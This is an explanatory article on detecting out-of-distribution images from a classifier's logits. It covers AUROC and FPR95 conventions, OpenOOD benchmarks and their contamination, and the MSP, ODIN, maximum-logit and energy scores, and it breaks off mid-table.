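# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs from a neural network's logits: the largest logit, the other logits and their order

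## What is an out-of-distribution input, and how is a detector scored?

An image classifier is a program, trained on labelled examples, that assigns every picture it receives to one of a fixed list of classes. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is a picture that belongs to none of those classes, such as a photograph of a teapot sent to a classifier trained on cats, dogs, foxes, trucks and ships. OOD detection is the task of flagging such inputs so that a person or another system can deal with them before anyone acts on the wrong label.

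Out-of-distribution detection is needed because most models are trained as if every input they meet in use will come from the same distribution as the training data. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a shared benchmark and code library for the field, calls this the closed-world assumption. In practice, inputs from outside that distribution also appear. The classifier gives no warning and often assigns a high probability to its wrong answer.

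Many detectors use only the classifier's logits, the raw scores it computes for each class and then converts into probabilities. Obtaining them takes no extra computation because the classifier already produces them. The largest logit carries some information about whether an input is familiar, and the others carry additional information. Researchers have built detectors that use the largest logit, the others, or both.

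### From picture to class

A modern classifier works in two stages. A deep network first turns the picture into a list of numbers, the activations of its last hidden layer. This list is the feature vector, written *h*. A linear layer then computes one logit for each known class *k*:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

Here $w_k$ is a list of weights learned for class *k*, and $b_k$ is a constant. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. For example, if the feature vector is (2, 1), the weights for "dog" are (3, −1) and the constant is 0.5, then the dog logit is 6 − 1 + 0.5 = 5.5. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and has no fixed scale.

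The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If three classes have logits (2, 1, 0), the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the softmax probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of (5, 4, 3) give exactly the same probabilities, because adding 3 to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels. Softmax therefore depends only on the differences between logits. Multiplying the original logits by five, to get (10, 5, 0), increases those differences and raises the top class's probability to 0.993.

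None of these steps lets the classifier answer "none of the above". The probabilities sum to one over the known classes, so the classifier has to divide all of the probability for a teapot among cat, dog, fox, truck and ship, and it returns whichever class has the most. An even split of 0.2 each would at least be a useful warning, but ordinary training does nothing to produce one for teapots, since the training set contains none.

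Often, however, the network is confident about a strange picture. If the picture produces a feature vector with large entries, the logits spread apart, and softmax turns the spread into near certainty, as it did with (10, 5, 0). The high probability then comes from the size of the features, not from resemblance to a training picture. Networks built with ReLU, a common activation function that keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, almost always give confident answers on inputs far enough from their training data. Some methods train on outside pictures, which could be given a sixth class, "other", but no collection of such pictures covers everything that might arrive.

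### What counts as out of distribution

A new picture can differ from the training data in its class or in its appearance. Suppose the five-class classifier was trained on sharp daylight photographs. Another sharp daylight photograph of a dog, from the same source, is in-distribution (ID). A photograph of a horse, taken with the same camera in the same light, shows a semantic shift because only its class is new. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives a blurry picture of a dog as its example of a covariate shift, where the input looks different but still belongs to one of the training classes. A scan of a handwritten digit has both shifts and is usually easier to flag than the horse. Benchmarks therefore sort their unknown classes into hard (near-OOD) and easy (far-OOD) test sets.

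By the usual convention, the horse and the digit are OOD and the blurry dog is not. Yang and colleagues say that for most tasks, "distribution" should mean the distribution of labels, and an OOD sample is one whose label does not overlap with the training labels.

Zhang and colleagues also give a formal definition, which they say earlier work lacked. It applies to distributions over pairs of an input and its label. A distribution is OOD relative to a reference distribution if, for any fraction below 100%, some region contains more than that fraction of the new distribution and a vanishingly small share of the reference one. In their example, a picture of a car is OOD relative to a dataset of animals because the pair "car picture, label car" has zero probability in the animal distribution.

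Taken literally, the density-based definition counts more inputs as OOD than the label rule does. If the training set has no blurred pictures, blurred dogs lie in a region where the training data has no probability, so they are OOD under this definition. But Zhang and colleagues count them as ID because a blurry dog is still a dog. Their benchmarks therefore use labels to separate ID from OOD, and the density-based definition is better read as explaining why unfamiliar inputs are a problem.

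Labels do not always determine whether an input is OOD either. For *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of benchmarks for medical images, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell cognitively normal people from patients with Alzheimer's disease on one type of MRI scan. They classed scans made with a different MRI setting as covariate shift. They classed CT scans from the same pool of subjects as near-OOD, although the two diagnoses still apply, because brain shrinkage is harder to see on CT and the features learned from MRI may not carry over. They treat a change of context as OOD when it is large enough that one would expect the classifier to become unreliable. That seems sensible for a hospital, but it makes the boundary a matter of judgement. They also point out that a hospital may want a detector to flag covariate shift itself, whereas tests of full-spectrum detection require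 it to accept covariate-shifted images of known classes. Most work on logit-based detectors defines OOD inputs by their labels.

### A score and a threshold

A post-hoc detector works with an already trained classifier, without retraining it. It computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, an input *x* with score *S(x)* is classified as OOD if *S(x)* ≥ λ and ID if *S(x)* < λ. Research focuses on the choice of *S*. Lowering λ catches more unknown inputs but also raises more false alarms on known classes. Many detectors instead give high scores to familiar inputs, and negating the score converts one form into the other.

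Post-hoc detectors don't change the classifier's training, so they don't reduce its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, was 95.06% accurate under every post-hoc detector they tested. Methods that change the training can make the classifier less accurate, and with one of them, CSI, accuracy was 91.16%.

Karunanayake, Seneviratne and Chawla (2023), who built a detector called ExCeL, divide the information available at the output layer into two kinds. Extreme information comes from the largest logit. Collective information is spread across the other classes, or across the outputs for many training samples. They argue that most post-hoc detectors perform worse than they could because they use only one kind. Four invented logit vectors, all with "cat" as the top class, illustrate the distinction.

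| Vector | cat | dog | fox | truck | ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| C | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In vector A, which we might hope to get from an ordinary photograph of a cat, the cat logit is clearly the largest and the other animals rank above the vehicles. B is A with 3 subtracted from every logit, so the gaps are the same but the largest logit is lower. C has the same largest logit as A, but the next-largest logits are close to it. D contains the same five numbers as A in an unusual order, with ship and truck above fox and dog. Detecting that D is unusual requires knowing which classes usually rank second and third when the picture is of a cat, which can only be learned from the outputs for many training pictures.

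### Measuring a detector

Zhang and colleagues state the formal goal of detection as minimising "open space risk", the share of OOD inputs among everything the detector accepts, with the ID and OOD distributions given equal weight. A detector that accepts 90% of ID inputs and 30% of OOD inputs has a risk of 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 25%. A detector can reduce this risk to zero by accepting only a few extremely typical ID inputs, so a useful measure must also count the ID inputs it rejects. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers mostly report other measures.

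The most common metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms as the threshold varies. AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen OOD input as more likely to be OOD than a randomly chosen ID input. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

Suppose a detector P gives high scores to familiar inputs, and someone tests it on five ID and five OOD pictures:

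- ID scores: 9, 8, 7, 6, 3
- OOD scores: 5, 4, 2, 1, 0

There are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. The ID inputs with scores of 9, 8, 7 and 6 scored higher than every OOD input, but the one with a score of 3 scored lower than the OOD inputs with scores of 5 and 4. So 23 of the 25 pairs are correct, which gives an AUROC of 92%. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling them all, or taking their logarithms if they are all positive, doesn't change the result. This makes it convenient to compare detectors whose scores have different units. But AUROC doesn't measure how wide the gap between the two groups is, or how hard it would be to find a good threshold inside it.

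A detector in use has one threshold, and FPR95 (the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate) measures performance at a single threshold. It is the share of negatives that the detector mistakes for positives when the threshold is set so that it correctly recognises 95% of positives. Lower is better. Papers differ on whether in-distribution or out-of-distribution inputs are the positives, so the definition is incomplete without specifying which.

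The same scores can give a different FPR95 depending on which class counts as positive. If ID is positive, detector P must accept at least 95% of the five ID pictures, which means all five, so it has to accept everything scoring 3 or more. That includes two of the five OOD pictures, the 5 and the 4, so FPR95 is 40%. If OOD is positive, the detector must flag all five OOD pictures, so it has to flag everything scoring 5 or less. That includes one of the five ID pictures, the 3, so FPR95 is 20%.

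AUROC does not move. Swapping the positive class and reversing the direction of the score leaves the same 25 pairs, and 23 of them are still in the right order. (A programmer who swaps the labels and forgets to reverse the score will get 8%, which is at least easy to spot.)

The choice of convention can decide which of two detectors looks better. Suppose a detector Q gives the ID pictures scores of 9, 7, 6, 5 and 4 and the OOD pictures scores of 8, 3, 2, 1 and 0. It separates the two groups except for one OOD picture, whose score of 8 wrongly marks it as very familiar.

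| Detector | AUROC | FPR95, ID positive | FPR95, OOD positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 92% | 40% | 20% |
| Q | 84% | 20% | 80% |

If ID is the positive class, Q wins because it lets through only one OOD picture. If OOD is the positive class, Q loses badly because catching that picture means also flagging four of the five ID pictures. Real test sets have thousands of pictures, so a single one can't change FPR95 this much. But FPR95 is still sensitive to the least familiar-looking ID inputs when ID is positive, and to the most familiar-looking OOD inputs when OOD is positive.

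Papers disagree on whether ID or OOD inputs are the positive class. In the paper on the first release of OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues took ID as positive. A year later, Zhang and colleagues took OOD as positive for v1.5, reasoning that machine learning usually treats the anomaly as the thing to be found. Karunanayake and colleagues ran their ExCeL experiments in the OpenOOD library but describe ID as positive. If the v1.5 code follows its own paper, its FPR95 measures false alarms on known classes, while a reader of the ExCeL paper would take the figure to be the share of unknown inputs accepted. To tell which of the two the printed figures measure, one would have to check the code of the release that produced them. The AUROC is the same under either convention.

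Later work is still inconsistent about which class is positive. *ProtoGCD* (2025), on sorting unlabelled images into known and new categories, treats ID as positive. Gutbrod and colleagues say they follow OpenOOD in treating OOD as positive, but they define FPR95 as the false positive rate when 95% of the ID data is correctly classified. These statements conflict because, if OOD is positive, the false positives are ID inputs flagged as OOD, and accepting 95% of ID inputs makes that rate 5% for every detector. Presumably they measured the share of OOD inputs accepted.

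*Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) points out that studies cite one another while switching between the two methods without saying so. It proposes marking FPR95 with the subscript "ID" or "OOD" to show which class is positive. *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (2023) uses a clumsier but unambiguous notation, FPR(S-OOD)@TPR(ID)=95, where S-OOD means inputs with a semantic shift.

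People who deploy a detector have a good reason to count ID as positive. A hospital or a factory has plenty of its own familiar images, so it can set a threshold that accepts 95% of them without having seen an unknown one. It has no representative sample of unknown inputs, which it would need to set a threshold that catches 95% of them.

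## What are detectors tested on?

Researchers have no representative sample of unknown inputs, so they use images from public datasets instead. They train a classifier on one dataset, then test whether a detector can pick out images from other datasets whose classes are not in the first. A benchmark specifies which datasets supply the known and unknown inputs, so that AUROCs from different papers are comparable.

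For several years, papers did not share standard test sets. Zhang and colleagues compared the test sets in more than 100 recent conference papers and found no consistent pattern. Yang and colleagues complained that some papers reported results only on datasets where their methods did well, and that scores on some benchmarks had passed 99%, which left little room to show progress. Their first release of OpenOOD, in 2022, offered nine benchmarks, four of them for OOD detection. Version 1.5 followed in June 2023 with stricter rules and larger datasets.

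### Building a benchmark

The CIFAR-10 benchmark in v1.5 shows the steps. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Zhang and colleagues train the classifier on the first group and split the second into 9,000 images for testing and 1,000 for adjusting the detector. They then choose six outside datasets:

- CIFAR-100, small photographs in 100 other classes
- Tiny ImageNet, small photographs in 200 classes
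- MNIST, handwritten digits
- SVHN, photographed house numbers
- Textures, pictures of 47 kinds of pattern
- Places365, photographs of scenes

Because they show CIFAR-10 classes, 1,203 images were removed from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365. An AUROC is computed for each outside dataset from the detector's scores on the 9,000 familiar images and all the images in that dataset. The near-OOD and far-OOD results are the averages of these AUROCs within each group, so a small dataset counts as much as a large one.

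The four standard benchmarks follow the same plan:

| ID dataset | Training images | ID test images | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 9,000 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | ResNet-18, three training runs |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 9,000 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | ResNet-18, three training runs |
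| ImageNet-200 | 200-class part of ImageNet-1K | 200-class part of ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | ResNet-18, three training runs |
| ImageNet-1K | 1.2 million | 45,000 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, already trained |

ImageNet-1K contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes and is the usual test of whether a method works at scale. ImageNet-200 is a version for researchers with less computing power. It shares its OOD sets with ImageNet-1K, so comparing results on the two shows how a detector's performance changes as the number of classes grows. The ResNets are convolutional networks, the standard design for image classifiers for years, and ViT and Swin are newer networks called transformers. Two further benchmarks test full-spectrum detection by adding covariate-shifted images to the ImageNet tests.

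Another way to get unknown classes is to split one dataset. Researchers in open-set recognition, a field with nearly the same goal, often train on six CIFAR-10 classes and treat the other four as unknown. Known and unknown pictures then come from the same source, so the detector can't rely on differences in camera or file format. But the classifier has only six classes to learn, which makes the test less like real use. Zhang and colleagues keep the whole training set and look for a near-OOD set from the same source. For example, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both subsets of an older collection called Tiny Images.

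### What makes a test set near or far

Zhang and colleagues sort the OOD sets for CIFAR into near and far groups by content. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are in the near group because, like CIFAR-10, they show distinct objects, such as bottles and apples. Digits, patterns and scenes are in the far group because they differ from CIFAR-10 in both subject and simple image statistics.

Sorting test datasets into near and far groups by subject doesn't work well for ImageNet-1K. Its 1,000 classes cover so many subjects that almost any photograph is close to one of them, and it is hard to say whether a plant species or a plate of food is closer to the training classes. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran the detectors first and put the datasets with the lowest scores in the near group.

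So "near-OOD is harder than far-OOD" is a finding on CIFAR but is true by construction on ImageNet. The near and far labels also changed between v1 and v1.5. In v1, Yang and colleagues defined near-OOD sets as having only a semantic shift and far-OOD sets as also having an obvious covariate shift. For ImageNet, their far-OOD sets were Textures, MNIST and SVHN, while iNaturalist and OpenImage-O were near-OOD. In v1.5 both are far-OOD, so a near-OOD score on ImageNet from 2022 is not comparable with one from 2023.

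The order of difficulty also depends on the detector. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives AUROCs for each dataset with Swin-T as the classifier. When the score is the largest softmax probability, the AUROCs are 71.8% on SSB-hard, 81.7% on NINCO, 83.3% on Textures, 85.8% on OpenImage-O and 89.9% on iNaturalist. This order agrees with the grouping into near and far datasets, though NINCO is 9.9 points above SSB-hard, the other near dataset, and only 1.6 below Textures, a far one. With SCALE, a detector that rescales the network's activations, the far datasets Textures (68.5%) and OpenImage-O (71.2%) are harder than NINCO (72.5%). Group averages don't show these differences, so scores for single datasets are worth checking when two detectors have similar averages.

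### Four faults in earlier tests

Many detectors have hyperparameters, which are settings that someone must choose. Zhang and colleagues list several well-known methods, including ODIN and a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, that were tuned on the test images.

Choosing a detector's settings separately for each test set inflates its results. Suppose, as an invented example, that a detector has one setting with three possible values, which give AUROCs of 90%, 85% and 80% on digits and 70%, 75% and 82% on textures. A researcher who picks the best value for each test set reports 90% and 82%. A user can't get both, because they have to choose one value before they know which inputs will arrive. The first value gives 90% and 70%, and the third gives 80% and 82%.

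Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, objected that the outliers available when a detector is set up may differ from the ones it is later used on. Their evaluation method, OD-test, uses one dataset as the known data, a second as outliers for tuning and a third as outliers for testing. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) applied this method to ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector and found that both detectors' performance depended on the tuning set. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, tuning on handwritten digits or printed letters worked best for detecting small pictures of clothing, while a different tuning set worked best for detecting Tiny ImageNet.

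Overlap between training outliers and test outliers is a more direct leak. Some methods train on outlier images, and if these include the classes in the OOD test set, the task becomes ordinary classification with one extra class. Zhang and colleagues admit that OpenOOD v1 had this fault. For the CIFAR benchmarks in v1.5, they took the 800 ImageNet-1K classes outside Tiny ImageNet and dropped 203 related to CIFAR classes, leaving 597 for training outliers. For ImageNet-200, they use the 800 ImageNet-1K classes outside ImageNet-200. They provide no training outliers for ImageNet-1K because they found it hard to collect images that don't overlap with the test sets.

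The outliers a detector trains on can resemble those it is tested on, even when the two sets share no classes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Outlier Exposure had the best near-OOD score on CIFAR-100 because the 597 outlier classes it trains on resemble Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. Post-hoc detectors don't train on outliers, so comparing them with methods that do is not quite fair on that benchmark.

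A researcher can also make the opposite mistake and label a class "unknown" when the classifier has learned it. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found an AUROC of 32.6%, far below chance, on a set of scanned documents. The "unknown" class was memos, which were in the training data, so the detector was right to score them as familiar. After he removed them and retrained the classifier, the AUROC on memos was 91.1%. He also checked 24 standard near-OOD and far-OOD pairs, and the check flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which he attributes to the real difficulty of that pair. Building tests from separate datasets seems to avoid this mistake.

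A third problem is that two popular test sets, LSUN-R and TIN-R, contain shrunken photographs with visible resizing artefacts. A detector can score well on them by reacting to the artefacts, without any information about the class. Zhang and colleagues exclude both sets.

The fourth fault was relying on a single training run, as OpenOOD v1 did. Training starts from random numbers, so two networks with the same design and data end up with different weights, and detectors built on them get different scores. Version 1.5 averages three runs and reports the standard deviation, which on the CIFAR-10 far-OOD sets was 0.14 points for a nearest-neighbour detector but 2.58 for ASH, a method that removes and reshapes activations. A one-point lead means little when the spread is that wide. The ImageNet-1K results still come from only one network of each kind, so they include no estimate of this spread.

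### Test images that show known classes

These benchmarks depend on the OOD images really being OOD. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023, *In or Out?*) checked this for ImageNet-1K by looking at 400 random images from each of the common test sets. They counted an image as in-distribution if it contained an object from any of the 1,000 classes, even in the background, and left out unclear cases.

| Test set | Images used | Group in OpenOOD v1 | Group in OpenOOD v1.5 | Images showing a known class |
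|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 10,000 | near | dropped | 57.0% |
| ImageNet-O | 2,000 | near | dropped | 20.2% |
| iNaturalist (plants) | 10,000 | near | far | 2.5% |
| OpenImage-O | about 17,000 | near | far | 4.9% |
| Textures | 5,640 | far | far | 25.6% |
| SSB-hard | 49,000 | not used | near | 41.6% |

The share was 59.5% in a selection from Places that many other papers use with ImageNet. Yang and colleagues had described four of the v1 sets, including Species, as carefully curated to remove known classes. Their 10,000 Species images may have been cleaner than the sample Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected, but fungi are the largest group in Species, and "mushroom" is an ImageNet class.

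Bitterwolf and colleagues distinguish two kinds of contamination in test sets. In categorical contamination, a test class overlaps with a known one. For example, Places has "hayfield" and ImageNet has "hay". In incidental contamination, individual images show a known class, such as a plane in a photograph labelled "sky" or a zebra in a Textures picture of stripes. Removing classes by name fixes only categorical contamination. After other researchers removed four overlapping classes from Textures, about 20% of the remaining images still showed known classes.

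SSB-hard matters most here because it is half of the near-OOD score on ImageNet. Its makers chose classes from ImageNet-21K, the much larger collection that includes ImageNet-1K, using distances in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. *probly* (2026) describes the hard half as the classes most easily confused with the known ones. Some are too close, such as "rainbow lorikeet", since ImageNet-1K already has "lorikeet". Closeness can't be the only cause, because the easy half of the benchmark was worse, at 53.4%. ImageNet-21K also has loosely defined classes such as "police dog", which mostly shows German shepherds, another ImageNet-1K class.

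This contamination can lower scores substantially. Suppose a detector ranks every truly unknown image in SSB-hard as less familiar than every ID image, and the 41.6% with known objects look as familiar as ordinary ID images. When an ID image is paired with an SSB-hard image, the detector ranks the pair correctly every time if the SSB-hard image is truly unknown and half the time if it contains a known object. Its AUROC is therefore 58.4% + 20.8% = 79.2%. If it accepts 95% of ID images, it also accepts about 40% of SSB-hard. These figures are rough estimates rather than limits, because a bird in a corner of the picture may look less familiar than a portrait of one, and a sample of 400 leaves the 41.6% uncertain by about five points either way. Zhang and colleagues use 980 of the original 1,000 classes, but dropping 20 can have removed only a small part of the problem. Contamination therefore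 probably accounts for some of the measured difficulty that put SSB-hard in the near group.

Contamination also penalises better classifiers. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of a flying fox with oranges behind it. A vision transformer confidently recognised the oranges, a known class, and this counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 classified the picture as a squirrel monkey, but with so little confidence that the detector flagged it, which counted as a success. After the researchers removed such images from the Species sample, the share of OOD images that the detector accepted fell by 25.6% for the largest softmax probability and by 33.2% for the Mahalanobis detector. The contamination had therefore also made the gap between the two detectors look smaller.

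One could argue that a detector should flag the flying fox anyway, because "orange" doesn't help someone who wants to know what the animal is. The picture is OOD under the label rule that most benchmarks follow. Bitterwolf and colleagues avoid the dispute by leaving such pictures out of their test set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects").

NINCO has 5,879 images in 64 classes, 35 of which come from Species. For each candidate class, the three researchers first checked definitions in WordNet, the iNaturalist taxonomy and Wikipedia. They rejected a class if it fitted any of the names attached to an ImageNet class. For example, they rejected Sumatran orangutans because one ImageNet class has "orangutan" among its names, even though another of its names is the Latin name of the Bornean species. They then inspected every image themselves, with a classifier's top five predictions shown beside it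 to help them remember the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They removed any image that showed even part of an object from an ImageNet class, any doubtful case, and any image missing its supposed subject, such as a photograph of animal tracks.

NINCO is clean but still hard. One of the best detectors tested on it accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often took for sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which the classifier took for bagels. A classifier trained on ImageNet-21K, which has a fur seal class, named the seals correctly in 92% of the pictures, so the images contain enough information to identify them. NINCO's makers chose its classes to be varied and difficult, so they are not a random sample of unknown things. The makers say that nobody can sample at random from all the concepts a classifier might meet.

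"In or Out? Fixing ImageNet Out-of-Distribution Detection Evaluation" supplies 17 sets of simple artificial images, including plain black and plain white ones, which a camera might produce if it broke or something covered the lens. Several detectors that did well on photographs accepted all the black images when used with some classifiers. OpenOOD's standard benchmarks have no test of this kind.

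The ID data also contains errors. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* that 655 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images belong to none of its classes. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million industrial images, lists accidental exposure during pre-training as a weakness of existing benchmarks. A network pre-trained on ImageNet-21K may already have been trained on labelled images of some of the "unknown" classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested for this effect by comparing NINCO classes that are in ImageNet-21K with those that aren't, and found no substantial difference in how much pre-training helped.

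### What the validation images assume

To stop researchers tuning on test data, v1.5 comes with separate OOD validation images for choosing settings. The CIFAR benchmarks use 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes, and the ImageNet benchmarks use 1,763 images from OpenImage-O. These images share no classes with the OOD test sets. The software tries each candidate setting on the validation images and uses the one with the highest AUROC for the final test.

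This is much better than tuning on the test images, but some of the test images come from the same collections as the validation images. Tiny ImageNet is a near-OOD test set for CIFAR, and OpenImage-O is a far-OOD test set for ImageNet. Tuning can therefore fit a detector to the general look of a collection it is later tested on, which the OD-test scheme would not allow. On ImageNet, the far-OOD average is more likely to be affected than the near-OOD average, because neither near-OOD set comes from OpenImage-O.

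The larger assumption is that any OOD images are available for tuning. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) points out that they rarely are outside benchmarks. One substitute is to make artificial outliers, either from random noise or by altering known images until they are unlikely under the classifier, but the strength of the noise or alteration is then another setting to tune. Detectors with no settings, including the plain largest logit, need no tuning, so their benchmark scores should carry over to practice more directly than those of detectors that needed the validation images.

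### OpenOOD since 2023

As of June 2026, v1.5 was still the latest release. The code has kept growing, and Yang and colleagues' project page now lists more than 60 methods, including SCALE and several others from after 2023. The page's source text contains a request for help with a version 2.0 that would cover language and vision-language models, but the maintainers have hidden this request from the displayed page.

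The public leaderboard, OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), has one ranking for each of the four standard benchmarks and two for full-spectrum detection. In January 2026 its front page still gave the number of methods as 40, and its only news item was the launch in June 2023. Researchers have to ask for their method to be added, so a detector's absence from the rankings isn't evidence about its quality, and the top entry isn't necessarily the best published result.

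Papers from 2026 still report scores on SSB-hard, NINCO and the three far-OOD sets. The separate code library pytorch-ood reproduces the v1.5 ImageNet benchmark and adds the medical benchmarks from OpenMIBOOD. *OpenHAIV* (2025) describes OpenOOD-VLM, an offshoot for detectors that use models trained on both pictures and text. For detectors that use only a classifier's logits, v1.5 remains the common test, and it includes the contaminated images in SSB-hard.

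## What does the largest logit reveal?

The simplest detectors score an input by its largest logit or by a number computed mainly from it. Four of them, introduced between 2016 and 2020, differ in how much the remaining logits can change the score.

### The largest softmax probability

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the probability of the predicted class as the score. With $z_{\max}$ for the largest logit, this maximum softmax probability (MSP) is

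$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k = \frac{e^{z_{\max}}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), their paper also coined the term "out-of-distribution detection".

They tested the score on images, text and speech. It detected photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95% for a CIFAR-10 classifier and 91% for a CIFAR-100 classifier. It did worse on text, with an AUROC of 75% when they trained a classifier on 15 newsgroup subjects and tested it on five others.

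They also fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits. The average top probability was 91%, which makes no sense as the chance that the answer is right. But real digits usually scored even higher, so the top probability was still useful for telling digits from noise, with an AUROC of 90%.

### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, added two steps to MSP and named the result ODIN. One step divides every logit by a temperature *T* before applying softmax:

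$$S(x;T) = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary MSP. Raising it makes the probabilities more even and can change which of two inputs scores higher. For example, the logits (10, 7, 0) and (10, 6, 6) score 0.953 and 0.965 at *T* = 1, so the second input looks more familiar. At *T* = 10 they score 0.474 and 0.427, so the first does. The order changes because ordinary softmax gives most weight to the closest runner-up, and raising the temperature shifts weight towards classes with much lower logits. In the limit, only the average gap below the largest logit affects the ranking. This can help because a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog tends to produce a fairly high cat logit and much lower vehicle logits, as in the first vector.

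The other step changes the picture itself. ODIN moves each pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the top probability:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big)$$

ODIN then scores the altered picture. The logarithm of the score rises by approximately ε times the sum of the absolute gradients over all pixels. If, for example, that sum were 200 for a familiar picture and 50 for an unfamiliar one, an ε of 0.0012 would add 0.24 to the first picture's log score and 0.06 to the second's. Liang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images tended to have larger gradients than most OOD images. Computing the gradient requires access to the whole network, so full ODIN needs more than the logits.

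At a threshold that accepted 95% of ID pictures, ODIN cut the share of cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures wrongly accepted as ID from 34.7% to 4.3% for a DenseNet (a type of convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10. For a Wide ResNet, another convolutional network, the share fell only from 38.9% to 23.4%. ODIN helped much less when the new classes came from the same dataset as the training classes. For a DenseNet trained on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and tested on the other 20, it reduced the share wrongly accepted from 84.1% to 81.1%.

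ODIN's *T* and ε were tuned on 1,000 images from each OOD dataset, which, as *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out, can give a different ε for every dataset. ODIN's 4.3% false positive rate is probably too optimistic, as are other results from tuning separately for each test set.

### The maximum logit

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, dropped the softmax and used the largest logit directly:

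$$S_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) = \max_k z_k$$

One reason to use the largest logit instead of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is that large datasets contain many similar classes. Suppose a classifier is given a clear photograph of a dog and assigns two similar breeds a logit of 12 each and every other class a much lower one. The largest logit is still 12, but the MSP is only about 0.5, so a detector that uses the MSP may flag the photograph even though the classifier is only unsure which breed it shows.

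Using the largest logit instead of MSP barely changed the average AUROC on CIFAR-10, which has few similar classes (90.22% versus 90.08%). With an ImageNet classifier, the AUROC rose from 80% to 87% on Textures and from 75% to 77% on LSUN, a set of scene photographs. With a classifier trained on Places365, the average AUROC rose from 76.0% to 85.8%, but about half of that gain came from computer-generated blobs, where the AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. On photographs of 69 scene types missing from the training classes, it rose only from 61% to 64%. The evidence that the largest logit works better on realistic unknown classes is therefore weaker than the averages suggest.

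The maximum logit also works when an image can have several correct labels at once, a case softmax isn't designed for. On the multi-label dataset MS-COCO, its AUROC was 90.3%, and applying softmax to the logits first lowered this by 19.6 points. The average of the logits scored 55.5%, only slightly better than chance (50%).

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested the scores on individual pixels of driving scenes. On one set of real scenes with unfamiliar objects, the AUROC rose from 87.7% with MSP to 92.6% with the maximum logit. MSP produced many false alarms along the edges of ordinary objects. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that where a road meets a car, the probability splits between the two classes, while the largest logit can stay level as the top class changes from one to the other.

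### The energy score

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses every logit:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

Here *K* is the number of classes. The name "energy" comes from physics, where a system is more likely to be in a low-energy state. Familiar inputs should have low energy, so the detector uses −*E(x)*, the log-sum-exp of the logits, as its familiarity score.

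In one example, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a top probability of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 to a photographed house number, but their log-sum-exp scores were 11.19 and 7.11. Over six OOD datasets, energy reduced the average share of OOD images accepted at the chosen threshold from 51.0% to 33.0%. It was only slightly better at ranking inputs overall. The average AUROC rose from 90.9% to 91.9%, although AUROC fell on Textures and SVHN.

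The invented vectors from the first section show how the scores differ. A is (8, 3, 2, 1, 0), B is A with 3 subtracted from every logit, and C is (8, 7, 6, 5, 4).

| Vector | MSP | MSP at *T* = 10 | Maximum logit | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
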